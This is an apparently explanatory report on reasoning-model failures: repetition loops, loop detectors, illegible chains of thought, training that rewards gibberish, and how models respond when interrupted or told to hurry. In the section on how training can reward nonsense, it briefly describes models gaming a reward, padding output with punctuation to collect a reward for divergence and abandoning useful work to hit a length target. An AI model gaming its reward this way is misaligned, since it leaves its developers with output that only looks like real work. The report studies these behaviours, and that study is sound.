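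The models generally looped more often on hard problems. At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, started to present it and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

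### When restating is likelier than the right step

Errors in learning can cause loops in at least two ways. One begins where the next step in the trace is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the right step there with probability 1 − p and restates earlier text with probability p. Restating is easy to imitate because it works the same way in every problem. The right step is harder to imitate because it depends on the problem, and the student hasn't learned to distinguish it among n plausible steps.

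Training adjusts the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. If q₀ is the student's probability of restating and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the n steps, training minimises

−p × log q₀ − (1 − p) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ) ÷ n

The minimum is at q₀ = p, with each of the other probabilities equal to (1 − p) ÷ n. The student learns exactly how often the teacher restates, but has to spread the remaining probability evenly over all n steps.

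With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five forward steps has a probability of 0.14. Together the forward steps have a probability of 0.70, but each is less likely than restating. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely option, so the model restates. That returns it to nearly the same point, where restating is again the most likely option. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable forward steps are enough to cause this.

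Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though it comes from spreading probability too thinly and doesn't require the model to have any attitude to risk. They tested the idea by training a small transformer on an artificial maze. A start point led to a junction with five paths, and the only hard decision was choosing the one that led to the goal. At every point, the training traces moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

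At temperature zero, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of runs, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the looping disappeared. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the small models for it after a reader found a software error.

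Real traces contain loops that look similar. One AIME problem asks about twelve letters paired into two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The small OpenThinker3 model restated the rule about alphabetical order until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. At temperature zero, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's 50.

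### The same mistake at every restart

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the maze, each training trace followed a randomly chosen path to the end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the five paths a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, for example 25% for one path and 15% for another.

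These small errors do harm because they tend to persist from one visit to the next instead of changing at random. The model's most likely choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so at temperature zero it kept following the same wrong path. On average, it took its most frequent path about 12 times in a run, and it reached the goal in only 44% of runs.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the text make new ones more likely, but this self-conditioning can't fully explain the repetition here. The second most likely choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. At temperature zero the model never takes its second choice, so the text contains no earlier example for it to copy.

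The small OpenThinker3 model did something similar on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake and the contradiction about five more times.

Pipis and colleagues removed these loops in the maze by making the training traces slightly less likely to repeat a path. At temperature zero, the retrained model never took the same path twice and always reached the goal. Nobody has yet shown that the same change would work for a full-sized reasoning model, where it is much harder to say what counts as an untried path.

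### How repetition strengthens itself

Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the text, which makes a further copy more likely. In the two OpenThinker3 traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Training data probably contributes to this, because it includes some long runs of repeated text, where a passage that has appeared ten times in a row will often appear an eleventh time.

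A small amount of looping data is enough to make a model get stuck. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every 1,000 maze traces with an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start began near 0.3 but rose towards 1 as a loop went on. This increase makes loops last much longer. If each repetition has a 90% chance of leading to another, a loop has a 12% chance of lasting 20 more repetitions. If each has a 99.9% chance, the loop has a 98% chance of lasting that long.

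*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) found a related pattern in the model's attention, most of which went to the first few tokens and the most recent 128 or so. During a loop, the recent tokens all repeat the same text, so the model relies mainly on that text to predict what comes next.

Even a better model can get caught in a loop that has already started. QwQ-32B found the mistake and reached the right answer in all five attempts when it took over the divisibility problem at the student's first contradiction. When it took over much later, after the student had begun repeating one line, it looped in all five. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the text itself can keep a loop going, even in a model that would not have started one.

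### What temperature can and can't fix

Raising the temperature increases the chance of picking less likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example, where restating has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five possible steps has 0.14. It assumes the probabilities don't change as the model repeats itself.

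| Temperature | Chance of restating | Average restatements before a forward step | Chance that the forward step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit | It never takes one |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop sooner, but the model still can't identify which of the five steps is right, so it usually takes a wrong one.

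The maze experiments show the same limitation. When the training traces sometimes explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average and reached the goal in 72% of runs. A perfect learner would have needed 24.6 steps and almost always succeeded. In the maze where every path was equally likely, the model's errors were small, and raising the temperature was enough to bring accuracy to about 99% and make the runs about as short as a perfect learner's.

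Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning tasks. The setting has no effect on the later Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues built a test called LoopBench from 700 problems of the kinds that seemed most likely to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as working out a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are logical paradoxes or puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers also told the models not to skip any steps.

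A reasoning model can get stuck repeating a string of digits, called a number loop, or repeating sentences, called a statement loop. Number loops are harder to identify because the correct result of some calculations also repeats. The decimal expansion of 1/7, for instance, repeats 142857 forever. Duan and colleagues never asked for more than 500 digits, so that they could tell a long calculation from an endless one.

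| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, reasoning on | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, reasoning off | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning off | 6.7% | 0.0% |

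Number loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. In all six models that ran both with and without reasoning, statement loops were more common with reasoning, though the increase was sometimes tiny. Claude Opus 4.1 had them on none of the 700 problems without reasoning and on two with it. Number loops were less common with reasoning in five of the six models.

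These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Duan and colleagues chose the problems to provoke loops. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never looped, with or without reasoning.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, but their results agree with those of Pipis and colleagues for the family both groups tested, the R1-distilled Qwen models. The combined loop rate of these models fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. For Qwen3, it stayed between 27% and 31% at all three sizes. Size probably matters within some families, while differences in training can matter more between families.

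The two kinds of loop also start differently. A number loop usually begins when a calculation produces a run of repeating digits that fills the recent text. A statement loop typically begins when the model can't find a solution but keeps going. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common just before the loop, and the model's attention to them rises. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention triggers the loop, but it might equally be a sign that the model is already stuck.

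### Warning signs before a loop

Statement loops often begin before any sentence repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups by the model's internal state while it wrote them. Shortly before the text began to repeat, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups, although the wording still varied. After the repetition began, the internal states at matching points of successive repetitions became almost identical.

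This makes early detection possible. A simple classifier, trained to tell normal text from loops, gives each new sentence a score x, which is higher if the internal state looks more like a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. The total grows only if the scores stay above r, so a single odd sentence has little effect. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

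Across eight models, the detector caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal traces. Duan and colleagues call this rate low, but it would be a serious problem in practice because real loops are much rarer than in their test set, where they made up half the cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs loop. If the detector caught 76% of loops and raised false alarms in 28% of normal runs, as it did for one model, it would raise 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones. Stopping a run at every alarm would then ruin far more good answers than it saved, though a milder response, such as temporarily raising the temperature, might still be worthwhile.

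### Trapped near a solution

Some models can get stuck before they write anything. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that repeatedly run an internal state through the same layers until their answer stops changing. It tested Equilibrium Reasoners, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models, the Tiny Recursive Model and Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters. The tasks were Sudoku, mazes, the number game Countdown and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

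The internal state usually starts from random numbers. Lai and colleagues changed only these numbers, keeping the model and puzzle the same. On hard puzzles, two almost identical starting points could lead to very different solving times. A map of the solving times formed a fractal, a pattern that shows new detail as you zoom in.

When Lai and colleagues converted the intermediate states of slow runs into answers, they found solutions that were almost right: Sudoku grids with a repeated digit and maze routes that led into dead ends. Such states are saddle points. A ball near the centre of a horse's saddle rolls towards the middle from the front or back, then slowly off to one side. If a state's distance from the saddle point doubles with every pass through the layers, a state that starts a millionth of a unit away needs about 20 passes to get one unit away.

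The delays seem to be a side effect of learning to escape from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues followed a small model as it learned to solve systems of equations. Early in training, it settled quickly on wrong answers and stayed there. As it learned to solve the problems, those wrong answers became saddle points, which slowed the model down but no longer held it permanently. However, a related design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can stay at a wrong answer forever, according to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026).

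Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably make modern AI models reason slowly. Their evidence is much narrower, because they didn't test any chatbots that reason in writing. They also left out cases where fewer than 90% of the starting points led to the same final answer, or where more than 1% ran out of time. Their results therefore describe delays that usually end in an answer, unlike loops in written text, which often never end.

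### Reports about Gemini 3

Developers on Google's forum have described loops in the company's Gemini 3 models. These are unverified anecdotes, and developers whose requests work normally have little reason to post.

In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, a developer writes that about 30% of requests failed when long prompts asked for output in JSON, a format for structured data. The thinking summaries contained dozens of statements that the JSON was valid, but the model never output it. This resembles the Phi-4 loops, in which the model had finished the work and kept announcing the answer. The developer could see only summaries, so it is unclear whether the hidden trace repeated itself word for word or kept checking the format in new words.

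Another post, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, reports loops in 3–5% of requests when the developer sent more than 100 at once. When a run hit its token limit, the developer received the unfinished reasoning as the answer. In a third thread, *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a user describes getting "end." repeatedly until the tokens ran out. The user blamed a setting that forces the output to follow a JSON template by blocking tokens that don't fit. If the template blocks the tokens the model needs to finish, the model may be unable to stop. The user reports that removing the template solved the problem.

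If the reports are accurate, formatting requirements, blocked tokens or heavy traffic may have triggered the loops. None of the three developers had evidence that long reasoning caused them.

### Is a long trace the cause or the symptom?

A model that gets stuck repeating itself produces a long trace, so loops and length would be correlated even if length never caused a loop. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, suppose 20 loop for reasons unrelated to length and continue to the token limit, while another 29 reach the limit because their problems need a lot of work. Looping runs would then make up 41% of the runs that reach the limit and none of the shorter runs.

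Most of the evidence so far fits this explanation. Statement loops tend to follow an impasse and are more common on hard problems. A smaller reasoning budget would end such a loop sooner, but it wouldn't help the model find the missing step.

Length can still contribute to looping. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that too many insertions of "Wait" made the output loop. This method, called Budget Forcing, is the one Ghosal and colleagues also used. Metel, Cui and colleagues saw the same looping in their own experiments. In both cases the researchers chose the length, so the loops can't have been what made the traces long. But a text full of inserted "Waits" is unusual, so length may not be the only cause. QwQ-32B's failure to escape its student's loop also suggests that the content of the text so far matters at least as much as its length.

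### Keeping only the shortest thought

Metel and colleagues tried to stabilise long reasoning by deleting most of it from the model's cache, which normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Attention reads from this cache as the model generates text, so the model can no longer attend to a deleted passage.

Their method, Min-Seek, works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it would normally stop.
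2. The software inserts "Wait", and the model writes another thought.
3. The software keeps the shortest of these extra thoughts in the cache and deletes the others. The user's question and the original reasoning always stay.
4. After enough rounds, the model answers, in some versions after one final thought.

If the extra thoughts are 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens long, the cache holds the first thought after round one, the second after rounds two and three, and the fourth after round four. The software also renumbers the remaining tokens to close the gaps, so the distance back to the question doesn't keep growing as the reasoning goes on. Deleted thoughts can still have some influence, because the model may have written a later thought while an earlier one was still in the cache.

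Metel and colleagues keep the shortest thought and delete the longer ones because sound reasoning tends to be direct, while a model that has gone wrong writes more as it tries to recover.

The tests used two R1-distilled Qwen models from 2025 and five sets of maths, science and general questions. The table shows the average relative improvement over each model's normal accuracy.

| Model | Budget Forcing at its best, with 2 extra thoughts | Min-Seek with a limit of 100 extra thoughts or none |
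|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| 7B | 9.0% | At least 9.5% |

For the larger model, Min-Seek was barely better than Budget Forcing's best result. Its main advantage is that accuracy stays high as the reasoning continues, so nobody has to find the right number of extra thoughts. Budget Forcing also took 29% longer than Min-Seek for the smaller model and 44% longer for the larger one.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because each model answered each question only once per setting. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so going from 6 right answers to 7 counts as a 17% improvement. Budget Forcing also keeps every thought in the model's context, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing the shortest thought helps or whether any single thought would work as well. Wu and colleagues' method of summarising and starting afresh let reasoning continue for far longer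 without losing accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving the model less old text to read.

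## Why does some reasoning turn into unreadable text?

A trace can stop making sense even if the model isn't stuck in a loop. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes this passage from OpenAI's o3: "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage. Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." Users rarely notice this because many products hide the trace and the final answer is usually normal. In Jose's tests, the models always returned to readable text for the answer.

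Unreadable traces take several forms, which probably have different causes. The odd passages from o3 use real English words in strange ways and often repeat them. Jose also found traces from DeepSeek's R1 that turned into unrelated fragments, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" in the middle of a chemistry problem. Other models write in a shorthand, with an occasional Chinese word, that is hard to read but makes sense.

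### A study of 14 models

Jose tested 14 models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. He removed the answer options to make the questions harder, then split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade them for readability. A score of 1 means the text is easy to read, and a score above 5 means it is difficult to follow.

Ten of the 14 models were reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ were often illegible and Qwen3-235B sometimes was, while the six Claude models were far more readable. DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero from an ordinary model, V3, which almost never wrote illegible text. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

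Traces usually began in clear language and became less legible later. Jose doubts that the models simply can't stay coherent over a long text, because they wrote a coherent answer right after the least legible part of the trace. This is a good argument against a general loss of ability, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. Jose suggests that a model starts in the readable style it learned earlier in training, and that each token can pull it further out of distribution. When the trace ends, the model would then return to the familiar style of an answer.

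He also points out that a model's size had little to do with its legibility. If weak handling of long texts were the cause, smaller models should have been less legible. According to the abstract of Jose's paper, however, larger models with the same type of training tended to be less legible. The two accounts conflict, but neither fits the long-text explanation.

Harder questions produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted the scores for length. But a proportional adjustment may not fully remove the effect of length. If every trace became unreadable after its fifth chunk, a trace of 6 chunks would be 17% unreadable and a trace of 12 chunks would be 58% unreadable, however hard the question was.

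### The same model on another host

The R1 results have since turned out to be unreliable. Jose had accessed the model through Targon, a company that runs open models for other people. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the test with the same code on another host, Novita. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.)

| R1 on 100 questions, three attempts each | Targon | Novita |
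|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Both hosts seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. R1 also answered more questions correctly on Novita, so Targon had most likely set the model up badly. Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results were less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident.

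*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Automatic grading adds more uncertainty. In a comment on Jose's post, the paper's author says that different grading models gave inconsistent scores and might have marked traces down for Chinese words that made sense in context.

The comparison between R1 and V3 is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning causes illegible reasoning. R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek reported the problem in that model and then fine-tuned R1 to reduce it. In Jose's data, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30, which would suggest that the fine-tuning hardly helped. R1's score of 2.28 on Novita fits DeepSeek's account much better.

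### Does the unreadable text do any work?

If the nonsense helps the model solve problems, removing it should lower accuracy. Jose cut QwQ's traces where the illegibility score first reached 6 and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%, according to the abstract, while Jose's post reports a 36% rise in wrong answers. Both figures would be correct if, for example, accuracy fell from 40% to 19%.

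Jose took this as a sign that the illegible parts were useful. But the cut removed everything after the first illegible chunk, including any clear reasoning that came later, so accuracy could have fallen even if the illegible parts did nothing. Jose repeated the test with smaller chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Using smaller chunks removes less of the clear text next to the illegible parts, but it still removes any clear reasoning that comes later.

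A fairer test would delete only the nonsense. Even then, the gap might confuse a model used to seeing strange words there. One commenter suggested first training a model on cleaned traces to get it used to the change, and was 90% sure that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's. Neither reported running the experiment.

Another possibility is that models are inventing a more compact language. The LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* looks for signs of this in DeepSeek V3.2, whose training reduced the reward for long traces and for mixing languages. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in nearly complete sentences, then dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names.

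The shorthand saved almost no tokens. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when written out in full. Now and then the model used a Chinese word, usually one that fitted the sentence, such as the word for "at least". In another trace, the Chinese for "don't know either" ended in 到 instead of 道. Both characters are pronounced dào, so people who type Chinese phonetically often confuse them. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from human text. All this looks much more like an imitation of hurried human notes than a new language.

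Mixing languages may still help a little. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and reported that performance got slightly worse. Perhaps some ideas are easier to express in another language, or perhaps any additional goal interferes with training for right answers.

### How training can reward nonsense

Strange text could also be useless text that training happened to reward. Reinforcement learning typically reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them.

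Luck alone wouldn't make nonsense grow for long. Suppose a model tries a problem five times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.4. If training adjusts tokens by the difference from this average, those in a successful attempt get a push of +0.6 and those in a failed one a push of −0.4. For a stray word that appears in one attempt at random, the expected push is

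0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0

Training makes gibberish steadily more common only if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, perhaps because it tends to follow good reasoning. Meta reported something like this when it trained a programming model, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, after some attempts containing it had succeeded.

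One group of researchers produced gibberish on purpose by training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model further on GSM-8K, with a temperature of 1.5 and a small reward for less predictable text. In several runs, the model wrote more and more strange tokens, while its accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in more than one run. The researchers saw little or no gibberish when they lowered the temperature to 1.3 or removed the extra reward.

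The model still wrote the steps it needed in clear language between the strange words, so it seems to have learned to ignore the nonsense. Another copy of the model, trained for longer at temperature 1.5 on about 64,000 more varied maths problems, wrote some nonsense even at temperature 1.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for moving away from its original behaviour. It often solved the problem clearly, then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which earned the reward without affecting the solution. At a training temperature of 0.3, the traces often stayed readable throughout.

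These experiments show that a model can learn to write gibberish without using it. But the models were small, the problems mostly easy and the training conditions unusual. A larger model might gradually learn to use strange tokens that it was already producing.

One such use could be to escape a failed line of thought. 1a3orn suggests that filler might push old ideas far enough back in the text for new ones to emerge. In one trace, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the task. The model might have recovered just as well without the repetition. Filler can also do harm, as the random tokens did in Lei and colleagues' experiment.

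The strange words in o3 may have more than one origin. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, one of the researchers who studied o3's traces attributes most of the extreme repetition to safety training, which followed the training that improved the model's abilities. Before safety training, the model had already begun to use some words in new senses, but without such heavy repetition. nostalgebraist replies that even this earlier version was harder to read than any other company's models.

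### Pressure on length

Developers often penalise long traces to save computation, which might push a model towards dense, unreadable reasoning. The group that produced gibberish on purpose tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, but didn't find reasoning that was both illegible and useful.

In one run, the researchers asked the model for either 10 or 500 tokens of reasoning. When asked for 10, it used about 270 and got 86.5% of problems right, compared with 88.8% when asked for 500. It sometimes filled leftover tokens by inventing a second problem. In a longer run with a target of 50 tokens, it learned to write exactly 50 but mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In a third run, the researchers gradually lowered the target, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was generally still legible, though not always coherent.

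A forum anecdote suggests that requiring too much text may make gibberish more likely. A developer was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict events, and its reasoning traces kept getting shorter because it couldn't reason productively about the task. To stop this, the developer penalised traces outside a chosen length range. With a range of 600 ± 400 tokens, the traces looked normal. At around 1,000 tokens they became strange, and at around 1,600 they became complete gibberish. A higher temperature made the problem worse.

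The model may have filled the space with harmless words because it had nothing useful to add. But the developer was studying something else and deleted the logs, so nobody can check this account beyond one surviving example. The account also concerns pressure during training, and selecting a high effort setting doesn't retrain the model, so it is little help in predicting what that setting will do.

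### Measurements on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Its system card reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that would be about 55 tokens instead of one or two.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a reader who knows both languages may understand most of them. The measure would also miss o3's "disclaim disclaim vantage", which is entirely in Latin letters. However, Apollo saw foreign words more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a rise in their number might be a sign of trouble even if each word makes sense.

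Traces can also be hard to follow even when they contain no nonsense. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished traces from stronger ones and measured how much the traces helped the weaker models complete the task. They used 85,000 traces from 12 reasoning models. The traces of the most accurate and most efficient models helped least. A strong model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs, so a low score on this test doesn't mean that the reasoning has gone wrong.

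Claude's readable traces don't prove that reasoning stays legible by itself. According to commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Anthropic has said that it trained some earlier Claude models directly on how their reasoning looked. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but still initially trained those models on traces from the older ones. The commenters disagree about whether this explains Claude's legibility. Models from several other companies also write fairly ordinary English, and outsiders mostly don't know how those companies trained them.

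### When the answer is strange too

Unreadable reasoning and wrong answers can occur together because both are more common on hard questions. In the R1 runs on Targon, 71% of the traces that scored 7 or more ended in a wrong answer, compared with 40% of all traces. For the questions on which Targon's traces averaged at least 7, nostalgebraist found that R1 got 78% wrong on Targon and 48% wrong on Novita, where the traces were readable. R1 got only 29% of all questions wrong on Novita, so these questions were harder than average.

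Targon's faulty setup probably explains part of the gap between 48% and 78%. The gap also exaggerates the difference between the hosts, because nostalgebraist chose the questions on which Targon's traces had been worst.

Jose collected 100 attempts from QwQ at each of 100 questions to hold difficulty fixed. He found an average correlation of only 0.061 between legibility and success, with readable attempts doing better on some questions and worse on others. A commenter describes a separate test in which QwQ received complete traces and answered from them. Less legible traces led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared after the commenter controlled for length. An unreadable trace is therefore a poor reason to reject an answer that otherwise looks sound.

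Gibberish in the answer needs another explanation, since even the models with the worst traces in Jose's study still answered in clear language. nostalgebraist reports that badly configured hosts can produce random words in both the trace and the answer. The small models trained at high temperatures also wrote nonsense in both. So when both the trace and the answer are garbled, the cause is more likely to be the host or the temperature than the reasoning alone.

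## What happens when long reasoning is interrupted or partly lost?

A model's reasoning may be interrupted or partly lost when a user presses stop or sends a correction, the model reaches a token limit, or a program deletes old reasoning to save money. These events are more likely during a long run than a short one, so they could explain some of the odd answers that people blame on long thinking.

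A pause does no harm by itself, because the probability of the model's next token, p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), depends only on the question q and the tokens written so far. If the software stops after 5,000 tokens, waits an hour and gives the model the question and the same 5,000 tokens again, the probabilities are the same as if it had never stopped, provided the serving system restores everything correctly. An interruption changes the output only if it changes the text that the model continues from.

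| Event | What the model continues from |
|---|---|
| Forced stop, with an answer demanded | The question, the unfinished trace and a marker that ends the reasoning |
| Request to hurry | The question, the unfinished trace and a sentence asking for speed |
| New information | The question, the unfinished trace and the update |
| Token limit | Nothing, because generation ends |
| Session resumed without its earlier reasoning | The conversation so far, including answers and actions, but not the reasoning behind them |

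### An experiment with interruptions

The most thorough study of the first three events is by Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (a different Wu from the one behind *Reasoning Cache*). They first let a model M answer a question q normally, which gives a trace r of T tokens and an answer a. They then cut the trace at a fraction X of its length, added an interruption text i and had the model continue:

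M(q, r₁, …, r_XT, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r′ is any further reasoning and a′ is the new answer. For each kind of interruption, they measured the accuracy

A(X) = P(a′ is right | X, i)

and the number of tokens in r′ and a′ together. They made the cut at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the trace.

The math problems came from GSM-8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, and the programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and Magistral-Small-1.2, all from 2025 and since replaced by newer ones. Further tests used GPT-OSS-120B, two R1-distilled Llama models and Nemotron-3-Nano.

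Because the researchers chose the cut points and used the same questions throughout, question difficulty can't explain the differences between cut points. Cutting at a percentage of the trace is less realistic, though, because the full length isn't known until the trace is complete, and real users interrupt based on elapsed time. Someone who stops every run after 5,000 tokens will catch a 6,000-token trace at 83% and a 50,000-token trace at 10%. A fixed limit therefore stops the hardest questions after the smallest share of the reasoning they need.

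### Forced stops and spilled reasoning

In the simplest forced stop, the software closes the trace and the model has to start its answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the share of the trace written before the stop. The main exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on some AIME and programming runs when stopped late than when it finished the trace.

Wu and colleagues also grouped the AIME problems by the length of the full trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. Stopping the three main models early made almost no difference to accuracy on the problems with the shortest traces. Accuracy on those with the longest traces was low whether or not the models were stopped. Early stopping reduced accuracy mainly on problems with traces of medium length, which the models could solve if they had time.

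When the reasoning trace was stopped early on a hard task, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could grow to up to ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. It is one way that users can end up with half-finished working instead of a reply.

In one programming task, the model had to decide which road closures in a network would lengthen the shortest route. The answer began as ordinary code, then turned into pages of comments in which the model proposed a rule, found a counterexample and tried another. One comment reads "So I'm stuck again." The comments are much like an ordinary reasoning trace, but they appear in the answer, so a user who saw only this file might think that the model had broken down.

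A stricter version of the forced stop also opened the answer in its required format, such as the box for the final number in a maths problem. This made the maths answers shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming tasks, because the models could still reason in code comments. The small Qwen3-1.7B sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. On a question about three people's ages, it put 12 in the box, then worked through the problem and arrived at 24.

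Stopping a model's reasoning early saves fewer tokens than the shortened trace suggests if the model continues reasoning in its answer. Suppose a model normally writes a 10,000-token trace and a 500-token answer. Stopping the trace at 30% should cut the total from 10,500 tokens to 3,500, a saving of 67%. If the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, the total is 8,000 and the saving is only 24%. Accuracy figures also need caution, because a model that keeps reasoning in its answer isn't relying on the shortened trace alone.

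*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something similar in a method that trains models to write shorter traces. The method normally checks that the part of the trace it keeps can support an answer. Without that check, answers grew longer and accuracy fell on a selection of AIME problems, probably because the model had to finish its reasoning in the answer.

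### Telling a model to hurry

A model that is asked to hurry still controls how much more reasoning it writes. Wu and colleagues inserted a first-person passage in which the model acknowledges the user's request and promises to "deliver the solution without delay". The model then continues from the passage as if it had written those words itself.

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after the request, while the length of Magistral's output hardly changed. When the request came at 90% of the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because dealing with the request took longer than finishing. Accuracy held up on the easier maths problems but dropped by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

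Most of that loss came from runs in which the model closed its trace almost at once, which Wu and colleagues call panic. The name describes only the behaviour. They counted a run as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining context before ending the trace. At the 30% cut point, over 90% of the new errors came from such runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy, a slightly different quantity, to panic.

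The rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which had the most severe problem of the three main models, were:

| Point at which the request came | AIME runs with panic | LiveCodeBench runs with panic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Halving or doubling the 1% threshold barely changed the rates, though the threshold seems arbitrary and would allow up to 1,000 tokens of further reasoning with 100,000 tokens of context left. The AIME figures are evidence against the explanation that the model closed its trace because it had nearly finished. If that were the reason, abrupt endings should be most common at 90%, but they were rarest there.

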